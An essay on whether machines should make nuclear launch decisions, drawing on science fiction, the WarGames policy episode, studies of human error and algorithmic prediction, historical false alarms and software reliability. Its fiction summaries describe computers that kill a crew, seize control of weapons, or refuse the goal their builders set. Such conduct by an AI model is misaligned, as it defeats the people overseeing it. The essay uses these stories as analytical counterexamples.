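The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) attacks the claim that machines make fewer errors. Richard Daystrom has built the M-5, a computer that can run a starship with hardly any crew, so that people no longer have to die in space. It takes over the *Enterprise* for a war game, treats the exercise as a real attack and kills everyone aboard another ship. Daystrom had given it judgement by copying patterns from his own brain, and it has acquired his instability too. Captain Kirk persuades it that it has committed murder, and it shuts down. The crew survives because the commander of the other ships, who still has orders to destroy the *Enterprise*, holds fire when he sees that Kirk has left it undefended.

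In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), from the same series, the computers work exactly as planned. Two planets have been at war for about 500 years, but their computers only simulate the battles and calculate who would have died. Those people then report to chambers that kill them. Buildings and culture survive, and because the war is so orderly, neither side has much reason to end it. Kirk destroys the computers, and the two governments start to talk because they now face real bombing.

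This casts doubt on the first premise, that fear is one cause of bad decisions. On these planets the lack of fear has prolonged the war. A leader who dreads nuclear war may misread a warning, but that dread also gives the leader a reason to avoid the crisis in the first place. Kirk's solution is still a gamble, since the two planets might have chosen to bomb each other.

At the start of John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force orders its missile crews to launch without telling them it is a drill, and 22 per cent do not fire (Free Press Houston, *War Games*, 2007). An engineer named McKittrick concludes that the military must "get the men out of the loop" (quoted in IT Brew). The military replaces the crews with WOPR, a computer that has spent years playing simulated wars. A teenager, David Lightman, breaks into WOPR by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts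 a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR does not distinguish the game from reality. It shows a simulated Soviet attack on the military's screens and then tries to find the launch codes itself.

In the terms of the earlier formula, McKittrick has measured m, the chance of failing to answer a true warning, and set out to reduce it. But the crews who would not fire on a true warning might also refuse to fire on a false one. Removing them therefore also raises f, the chance of launching by mistake, because nobody is left in the silos to refuse when WOPR starts its countdown. McKittrick's drill could not measure f because the officers believed the order was real.

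Lightman and the designer of WOPR stop the machine by making it play noughts and crosses against itself. Two competent players always draw, and WOPR learns that some games have no winner. It then runs through every nuclear war scenario it has, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up, saying that "the only winning move is not to play". The ending presents the machine's logic as more trustworthy than the opening would suggest. But a draw at noughts and crosses harms nobody, so the lack of a winner is no reason to refuse a game. It is a reason to avoid nuclear war only with the further premise that the war would be terrible for everyone. A state that decides never to launch first also still has to decide what to do with its weapons.

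The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem admired Asimov's story about the Machines, and in *Golem XIV* (1981) he imagined a computer that refuses such a role. The Pentagon spends a fortune on a series of increasingly intelligent strategic computers, but the resulting Golem XIV has no interest in American military supremacy. It considers geopolitics trivial compared with the great questions of existence and remarks that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament. The army gives it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on the shortcomings of human beings and eventually falls silent.

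In *Golem XIV*, Lem grants that the machine is far wiser than its builders but denies that it will keep accepting the goal they gave it. The argument for machine rule needs both assumptions, because it expects people to set the goal and the machine only to calculate how to reach it. Golem also has no wish to rule, and a mind so superior to people's might have little interest in governing them.

The table sorts the stories by the premise that fails, though several of them damage more than one.

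| Story | The machine's task | What the author grants | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Defend the country and prevent war | Human error, machine accuracy, deterrence | A mistaken handover can be corrected |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Run the economy without harming people | Human error, machine accuracy, logic | People could tell that a handover was mistaken |
| "With Folded Hands" | Serve, obey and protect people | Human error, machine accuracy | Logic can get from a stated goal to the right decision |
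| "The Ultimate Computer" | Run a starship and spare its crew | The machine is faster than people | The machine errs less |
| "A Taste of Armageddon" | Calculate the dead in a simulated war | Machine accuracy | Human fear only makes decisions worse |
| *WarGames* | Fight and win nuclear wars | Logic, by the end | Keeping people in charge forfeits the gain |
| *Golem XIV* | Plan American strategy | Superior intelligence | The machine keeps the goal it was given |

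None of these stories really tests whether an automatic response prevents attacks, which was the subject of Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964).

### From WarGames to a presidential directive

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day, according to the Reagan Library's list of his film screenings. What followed is the best-documented case of a story about a military computer influencing policy. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews and Reagan Library documents. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan described the plot at length. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey told him a week later,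 "the problem is much worse than you think."

Fifteen months of memos and studies led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that government computers were open to interception and unauthorised access. It set up a steering group of senior officials and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for checking the security of government systems. Congress later overrode the directive because it gave a spy agency too much power over civilian computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on the first laws against hacking.

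A CIA routing sheet from September 1983 makes the film's influence on the directive less certain. It accompanies an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and describes the work as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The working group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and the sheet does not mention *WarGames*. According to the sheet, adding computers changed the policy's scope significantly, and the NSA's role in the new version was controversial. Reagan's question could explain the addition of computers, but officials revising a telecommunications policy in 1983 had other reasons to consider them. The film probably brought a known problem to the president's attention sooner, but it is not known whether the new directive would have appeared without it.

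The believable part of the film had also come from an expert. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist, whether an outsider could really telephone a military computer. Ware, who had warned about insecure networks in 1967 and had helped design software for the air defence command's real computer, told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. He had known for years about the weakness that alarmed Reagan, but had not managed to get it across in his papers.

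NSDD-145 does not address whether a machine should be able to launch missiles, which Badham thought was the film's real subject. He told an interviewer that "the more authority we delegate to computers, the more things we are abdicating" (in TCM's *WarGames*). Reagan seems to have taken the film differently. Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched hundreds of films with him, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it was the only one he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president. According to Weinberg, it reinforced Reagan's existing fear of an accidental launch, which was why he supported the Strategic Defense Initiative. The film may therefore have strengthened his attachment to that system, even though his officials told senators the following April that it might need a computer to decide when to fire, the kind of delegation the film warned against.

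### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, argued against learning from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). An author invents the outcome, so a novel about a computer that seizes power does not show how real computers behave. Something counts as evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to occur when the claim is true than when it is false. Studios would make films about murderous computers whether or not real ones were dangerous, because a computer that kept the peace for fifty years would be a dull subject. The existence of these films should therefore not change estimates of the danger.

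A well-told sequence of events feels more likely than a bare claim, even though each added event makes the whole sequence less likely. The computer Colossus takes over only if the government gives it control of the weapons, nobody keeps an off switch, the Soviet Union has done the same with its own computer, and both sides allow the two machines to be linked. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16.

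This objection holds against using stories as forecasts, but not against using them as counterexamples. If someone argues that a machine would be a good ruler because it would reliably prevent war, one coherent case of a machine that reliably prevents war but is not a good ruler is enough to refute the inference. *Colossus* provides such a case, however unlikely its plot. Asimov's story likewise refutes the assumption that a machine that only advises cannot rule.

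The fictional case has to be coherent, and authors can rely on implausible premises. Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of *Colossus* believable, except the idea that engineers would make the machine impossible to unplug. It also notes that the film conveys the machine's intelligence mostly through Forbin's admiring remarks and gives viewers little reason to think the machine could govern well. A supporter of delegation can answer Jones by promising to keep an off switch. That is reasonable, but it adds a condition to the original argument, and somebody has to show that the switch would work.

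Armed forces already use fiction to look for missing conditions of this kind. Spencer reviewed *Colossus* for a series on science fiction and future war, and New America mentions a group of science-fiction writers who advise American government agencies, as well as the Army Cyber Institute's graphic novels about future threats. The same method can be applied to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand. *Colossus* raises the question of who chooses the goal, which they answer by having the president pick the responses in advance. *WarGames* raises the question of how anyone would discover that the attack shown on the screens was not happening. In the film, the generals wait for the bases shown as destroyed to report that they are unharmed. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode relies on several algorithms agreeing and includes no such wait.

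## Human error: how people go wrong and where machines do better

The argument for letting a machine decide starts from the claim that people can make catastrophic errors, which few opponents of delegation would deny. But people go wrong in several ways, and machines are much better at preventing some kinds of error than others.

### Slips, mistakes, bias and noise

The psychologist James Reason defined error as the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal, according to *What do family physicians consider an error*, which compares definitions from the medical literature. Either the action or the plan can be at fault. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, divides failures of action into slips, in which someone does the wrong thing, such as pressing the wrong key, and lapses, in which someone forgets. These usually happen in routine work,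 when people who know how to do the job stop paying attention. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do but the plan is wrong, often because they believe something false, as when an officer takes a satellite launch for an attack and reports one.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. A missile officer who understands a launch order and refuses to carry it out has committed a violation.

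Computers do not get bored, so automating a routine task removes most slips and lapses, although programmers can still make them when writing the code. Mistakes are harder to remove, because a program will follow any false assumption its designers built into it.

Bias and noise are patterns across many judgements. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony illustrated them with several people's estimates of how long the same kitchen renovation would take. The average error is the bias, and the variation between the estimates is the noise.

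Suppose, as an invented example, that ten missiles appear on the screens in a drill. Four officers on the day shift report 12, 14, 16 and 18. Their average is 15, so they have a bias of 5. A common way to measure the total error is to square each officer's error and take the average, which gives 30. Of this, 25 is the square of the bias. The other 5 comes from noise, and is the average squared distance between each report and the shift's own average. The total always splits in this way:

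average squared error = (bias)² + (noise)²

Four officers on the night shift report 4, 8, 12 and 16. They disagree with each other much more than the day shift does, but their average is 10, so they have no bias and a total error of 20. By this measure they are more accurate than the day shift. A program that reported 15 every time would have no noise and a total error of 25, which is better than the day shift and worse than the night shift. A perfectly consistent machine may therefore be less accurate than a group of people who often disagree.

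Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. As the blogger Jason Collins puts it, two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right. If one person prices something at $200 and another at $400, the gap is two-thirds of their average. Averaging such gaps over every pair of people gives a noise score for the organisation. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 executives expected experts' judgements to differ by about 10 per cent. When researchers tested an insurance company, the median difference between underwriters pricing identical policies was 55 per cent.

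Other professions have similar problems. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) carries an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* that describes a study of American asylum cases randomly allotted to judges. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Individuals are also inconsistent. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their answers differed by 71 per cent on average. A program that applies fixed rules would give the same answer on both days.

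### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for the machine in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion, while in statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into an answer. Aegisdottir (2006) gives the example of a psychologist judging whether a client may be suicidal. The psychologist can rely on a clinical impression, or enter the client's details into a formula that also includes how common suicide is among similar people. Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

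Later reviews supported him. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) looked at 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Together, the two reviews imply that most of the remaining studies found little difference between the two methods.

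These studies compared ways of combining existing data to make predictions. People had already chosen which facts to record and which outcome to predict. The results therefore support the premise about machine accuracy only for the step from data to prediction. They do not show whether the data are true or the goal is right.

### The bail study

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which makes it a good test of machine learning. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' choices with those of an algorithm trained on past cases. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9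 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. The paper uses "crime" broadly, and in its New York City data the main outcome was failing to return to court.

The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, and it can badly distort an algorithm's predictions. Suppose judges jail some defendants who have clean records because they behave alarmingly in court. The only defendants with clean records whose later conduct is known are then the calm ones, who mostly cause no trouble. An algorithm that uses only the files would rate defendants with clean records as low risk, and would release the alarming ones too.

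Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the way courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, from a similar mix of cases. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and jail the 10 it considers riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 80, so their conduct is on record, and the researchers can compare it with the conduct of the strict judge's 80. This method can only test jailing additional people. The largest gains come from a simulation that also releases some of the people whom judges jailed, so those gains depend on estimates of how these people would have behaved.

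The researchers also checked whether judges might have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violent crime in particular, and found that violent crime fell too. The result is good evidence that judges misjudge risk. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, later cited it as showing that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. He added that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

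More recent comparisons use more open-ended tasks. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that require asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. A system built on a large language model, an AI system trained on text, solved about 80 per cent of them. Experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches, so the gap is weak evidence of how doctors perform in a hospital.

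In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models still trailed "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. After adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. Newer models may have closed the gap.

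### What carries over to a nuclear decision

In all these studies, researchers had many similar cases and could find out what happened in each. Nobody has such a record for nuclear war. A program built to recognise a nuclear attack must learn largely from simulations, and the people who write them have to decide in advance what an attack would look like. If they are wrong, the program will make the same mistake every time.

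Selective labels are also a worse problem in nuclear crises than in bail cases. When a leader holds back, historians can see what followed but not what an attack would have led to. President Kennedy's restraint over Cuba in 1962, for example, looks wise because the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Historians also can't use the method from the bail study, because there have been few nuclear crises and nobody assigned them at random to cautious and aggressive presidents.

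Noise is easier to study because researchers could measure it without knowing which decision is right. They could show the same simulated warning to many officials and see how often the officials agree. If half would launch and half would not, the outcome of a real warning would depend heavily on who was in charge. A machine would remove that variation, but the experiment could not show whether the machine's answer was the better one. A machine that consistently gave the worse answer would be much more dangerous than the variation among officials.

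Research on how leaders behave under nuclear threat relies mostly on history and general psychology. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, starts from a puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling tried to solve. If two states can destroy each other, a rational leader would never choose nuclear war, so it is hard to see why threatening it would frighten anyone. Schelling's proposed answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared the two sides to climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way.

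Pauly and McDermott object that even after an accident, nuclear war starts only if a leader chooses it, unless someone has built a doomsday machine. They see much of the danger in that choice. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an adversary as more united than it is, so they may take a stray aircraft for a deliberate provocation. After an attack they may want revenge even if it gains them nothing. People also become less sensitive to suffering as the number of victims grows, which psychologists call psychic numbing. On the podcast Trending Globally, Pauly and McDermott warned against assuming that leaders control their emotions better than anyone else.

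This supports the premise about human error, although the article offers a theory with historical examples and does not measure how often leaders go wrong. Many of its examples concern decisions leaders make long before a missile warning. In 1969 President Nixon sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace, hoping to persuade North Vietnam and its Soviet ally that he was irrational enough to do anything. According to Pauly and McDermott, the North Vietnamese saw through the act, while two of the bombers flew dangerously close to each other. A machine that took over only the final launch decision would not have prevented this, because Nixon had created the crisis before any such decision arose.

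In their theory, human emotion also helps deter attacks. A threat to retaliate after one's own country has been devastated may be irrational, but an enemy can believe it because people want revenge. On this view, a perfectly calm and rational president would be less likely to start a war by mistake but might be worse at deterring an attack. A supporter of machines could answer that an automatic response can be credible without anger.

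### When refusing is the right thing to do

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one explanation is that human weakness helped to prevent it. People who faced an apparent attack waited because they were afraid of being wrong or could not bear to cause millions of deaths. A decision-maker without those feelings might have followed the procedure.

An incident during the Cuban missile crisis supports both sides of this argument. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The captain then calmed down after talking to other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and the submarine surfaced. If Orlov's account is right, human weakness caused the danger and restraint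 ended it, though historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

The record as a whole is weak evidence that people can be relied on. The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) counted 37 episodes since 1945 described as close calls, of which 12 were technical incidents. If each of the 12 had carried a 1 in 10 chance of a launch, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still have been about 28 per cent, so a clean record does not rule out a very dangerous system. The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because if somebody had launched, there might be few historians left to study the decision. Tertrais himself thought that those in charge had been prudent and that most of the episodes had not come very close to nuclear war. But if he is right, there were also fewer disasters that human hesitation could have prevented.

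Refusal can be valuable even without a reassuring record. An officer who refuses a valid order has broken a rule on purpose by HSE's definition, though the rule itself may be at fault by Reason's. The procedure exists to defend the country, and following it on a false warning defeats that purpose.

The earlier formula shows when refusal helps. Let q be the chance that an attack is real, given that the procedure calls for a launch. F is again the harm of launching on a false warning, and M the harm of failing to answer a true one. Someone who refuses at random, with no insight into whether the warning is true, still reduces the expected harm if

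(1 − q) × F > q × M

If the two harms are equal, random refusal helps whenever q is below one half. If surviving submarines could still retaliate, so that M is only a quarter of F, it helps whenever q is below 0.8. An officer with some ability to tell true warnings from false ones would do better than random refusal. The calculation again leaves out deterrence, and an enemy who expected officers to refuse might be more willing to attack.

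Supporters of delegation can reasonably reply that if random refusals improve the results, the procedure calls for a launch too readily and should demand stronger evidence. A machine could apply the stricter rule more reliably than a frightened officer. This remedy works for any weakness that the rule's designers have noticed, but a person can also refuse for a reason the designers never considered. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did so in 1983, when he doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles. Engineers could have written that reason into a program, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

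## Infallibility: whether a machine can be free of error

People who promise an infallible machine could mean three different things:

- The machine executes its program correctly, so that the hardware carries out every instruction as written.
- The program meets its specification, which is the statement of what the machine is supposed to do.
- The specification fits the world, so that a machine that meets it does what people need.

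Suppose a warning program should raise an alarm when it counts five or more incoming objects. If a damaged memory chip changes the five to a four, the machine has executed its program wrongly. If the programmer typed "more than five", the program does not meet its specification. Even if the hardware and the program are both free of error, the alarm can be false, because the five objects may not be missiles. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast picked up what looked like a submarine-launched missile. William Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that the radar had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, identifies the object as a rocket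 body about to fall out of orbit.

Engineers have come close to making computers that execute their programs without error, mainly by duplicating hardware. For example, if three computers each gave a wrong output on one day in 10,000, independently of each other, and the majority decided, the result would be wrong only when at least two failed on the same day. That would happen on about 3 days in 100 million, or once in some 90,000 years. But if all three run the same program, a mistake in it produces the same wrong output on each, and the majority vote doesn't catch it.

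It is harder to show that a program meets its specification, because tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Programmers can instead try to prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, and assumed that the hardware worked. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, which audits for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions in the system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. Better tools have made proofs less work since 2009, and might one day make them possible for programs of that size.

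A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. Whether the specification allows for everything that can look like a missile depends on facts about rockets, weather and enemies.

### Turing on infallible machines

Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was answering an objection based on his own work. In 1936 he had proved that, for certain systems of logic, no mechanical procedure can determine for every formula whether the system can prove it. A machine built for that task must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. A mathematician who got stuck on the same formula would look for a new method, so people seemed able to do something machines could not.

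Turing thought this comparison was unfair. Mathematicians who try new methods also make blunders, and people forgive them and let them try again. If engineers allowed the machine an occasional wrong answer, it could attempt the formulas that an infallible machine has to leave unanswered. He added that the theorems put no limit on how intelligent a machine could be if nobody claimed it was infallible.

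His theorem does not apply directly to missile warning, which involves a limited range of sensor readings rather than infinitely many formulas, but the trade-off he described still applies. A machine can multiply with almost perfect reliability because a known procedure always gives the right answer. No such procedure exists for telling whether an unfamiliar radar pattern is an attack. The machine also cannot avoid error by declining to answer, because when missiles may be on the way, failing to answer before the deadline has the same effect as deciding not to launch on warning.

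### Four false alarms

The Air Force set out its requirements for a missile-warning radar network in November 1957. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that the network was to aim for 100 per cent reliability and to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The first radar, at Thule in Greenland, had only just started work when it picked up what looked like a massive Soviet attack on 5 October 1960. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent. The signals were echoes from the rising Moon, which the radar was powerful enough to detect.

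The radar had correctly detected something large in the right part of the sky. The specification was at fault, because the designers had not considered the Moon. A certainty of 99.9 per cent covers only the explanations that the designers have allowed for. Wright notes that accounts of what happened next range from a calm check to near panic. Time's *Television Actuals*, which describes a televised reconstruction, explains that the computers gave no launch point or predicted impact points for the objects, so NORAD's commander decided that it was not an attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York at the time. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks.

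The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. In a memo forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told President Carter that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had got into NORAD's live warning display, and that the system had automatically passed the warning on to other command centres, as its designers had intended. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. According to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), the pattern matched an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

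Sensor data discredited the warning. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre both received some satellite and radar data directly. Within a minute, officers at both noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him. Brown wrote that officials had judged the attack spurious in under six minutes, and praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But according to the headline on records published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The accounts conflict, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

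Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow moved into the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests but was refused for lack of money. After the failure, it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO.

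In June 1980 the hardware itself failed. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no missiles because they received their data by another route. SAC sent its bomber crews to start their engines anyway. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles too, and soon afterwards they showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

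According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different things. Even so, the Pacific airborne command post took off, and the alert lasted about half an hour. Engineers then changed the program to catch the error, but the change did not work properly when the error returned on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter about this in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD later could not get the suspected chip to fail again.

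A single cheap chip could imitate an attack only because the test message looked like a real warning. NORAD changed the format and installed a display of what it was sending out. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the machines' output. But they asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if faulty data had come first. Brown similarly worried that people who had seen repeated false alarms would ignore a true one.

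No official Soviet report on the alarm of September 1983 is public. The story comes mainly from interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, and the recollections of his former commander, Yuri Votintsev. Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from new satellites for detecting American launches. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computer indicated one missile launch, then four more. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like the flame of rocket engines, another natural effect the designers had overlooked.

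Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that an attack would begin with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and largely untested, according to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*. Soviet ground radars also detected nothing, though missiles would have taken some minutes to come within range. He later said that he had never been sure. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him with stopping a retaliatory launch. That goes too far, since officers above him would have had to believe the warning and the leadership to order the launch. But it was a bad time for a false report. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and an American intelligence review quoted by The World later concluded that the United States might by then have put relations on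 a "hair trigger".

A supporter of delegation could argue that a simple rule would have handled most of these cases. A machine programmed to act only when independent sensors agreed would not have responded to the alarms of 1979 and 1980, and no aircraft would have taken off. Engineers could also have programmed it to account for the Moon and for sunlight on clouds. But they learned about each of these faults from the alarm it caused, and GAO concluded in 1981 that no system can cover all exceptions.

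### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks, and that false alarms happen on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the sensors would detect 99, and 10,000 false alarms. About 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be genuine, since 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) is roughly 0.01.

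The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Invented case | True alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning system | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| False alarms a hundred times rarer | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent systems that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| The same two systems, but 1 in 100 false alarms affects both | 98 | 101 | 49% |
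| One warning system, in a crisis with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of attack | 99,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

Requiring two systems to agree helps far more than improving one of them, though it means missing about one more attack in a hundred. This is why the United States uses both satellites and radars. But the benefit depends almost entirely on the two systems failing independently. If even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in a computer that handles the data from both, an alarm is again as likely to be false as real. The NORAD computers were a shared source of error in 1979 and 1980, and officers could tell that the warnings were false because some of the sensor data reached them by another route.

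The real system had many more alarms to sort through. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, or nearly two a week. Four of these events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, and none led to the last stage, which includes the president. If the chance of attack were one in a million per day, each of those four events would have had about a 1 in 7,400 chance of being an attack.

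All of this also applies to human decision-makers, who are notoriously bad at taking base rates into account. A machine could do the sum correctly every time, so in peacetime it would almost never recommend a launch on a single warning, which is the conclusion Petrov reached. However, it would need a figure for how likely an attack was before the alarm, and its recommendation depends heavily on that figure. For the crisis in the last row, the sensors are the same as in the first row, but the alarm is probably genuine. Nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, so whoever supplies the figure is making a political judgement that largely determines what the machine will do.

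### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

When David Parnas resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's advisory panel, he wrote a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explaining why he distrusted the programme's software. He had years of experience with software for military aircraft and did not object to defence work as such.

Part of his argument applied to software in general. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of 10 and 20 tonnes can be fairly confident about how it will behave under 15, because small changes in the load have small effects. Changing one digit of a program's input can make it run a completely different series of instructions, so successful tests of two inputs are weak evidence about the inputs between them. A large program also has far too many possible states to test them all. In practice, programmers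 make such programs dependable by releasing them and correcting the errors that users find over several years.

Missile defence could not follow that path. The program would have to recognise missiles and decoys whose properties the enemy would try to hide. It would run on a network of computers, some of which might be destroyed during the battle, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Above all, a realistic test would require something like a full nuclear attack, and the system might be used only once. Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to solve this, because a proof would need a complete and correct specification, which nobody could write.

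To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gives false alarms on fewer than one day in a million, testers would need to run it for 3 million days, or about 8,200 years, without a false alarm. This is because a system with a chance r of a false alarm each day has a probability of (1 − r)ⁿ of getting through n days without one, and this probability falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3 ÷ r. Simulations could be run much faster, but they contain only the phenomena that somebody thought to include. In 1960 they would have left out radar echoes from the Moon, which caused a false alarm that year.

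The Strategic Defense Initiative's own panel, the Eastport group, accepted part of Parnas's criticism. In its report at the end of 1985, it advised against a tightly coordinated system and recommended many largely independent units, so that engineers could test each unit separately and infer how the whole would perform. Parnas replied that the units would still have to share information about targets, and that the group had assumed, without showing, that their failures would be independent.

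Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories told the Senate that the American telephone network already had most of the qualities that missile defence needed, being huge, widely distributed and very reliable. But unlike a missile defence, the network had handled real calls every day for decades, and nobody was trying to destroy it. Engineers had also tested it more thoroughly than almost any other system, yet in January 1990 a programming error in an update spread failures among the 114 main switches of AT&T's long-distance network, which all ran the same software. Tens of millions of calls failed over about nine hours.

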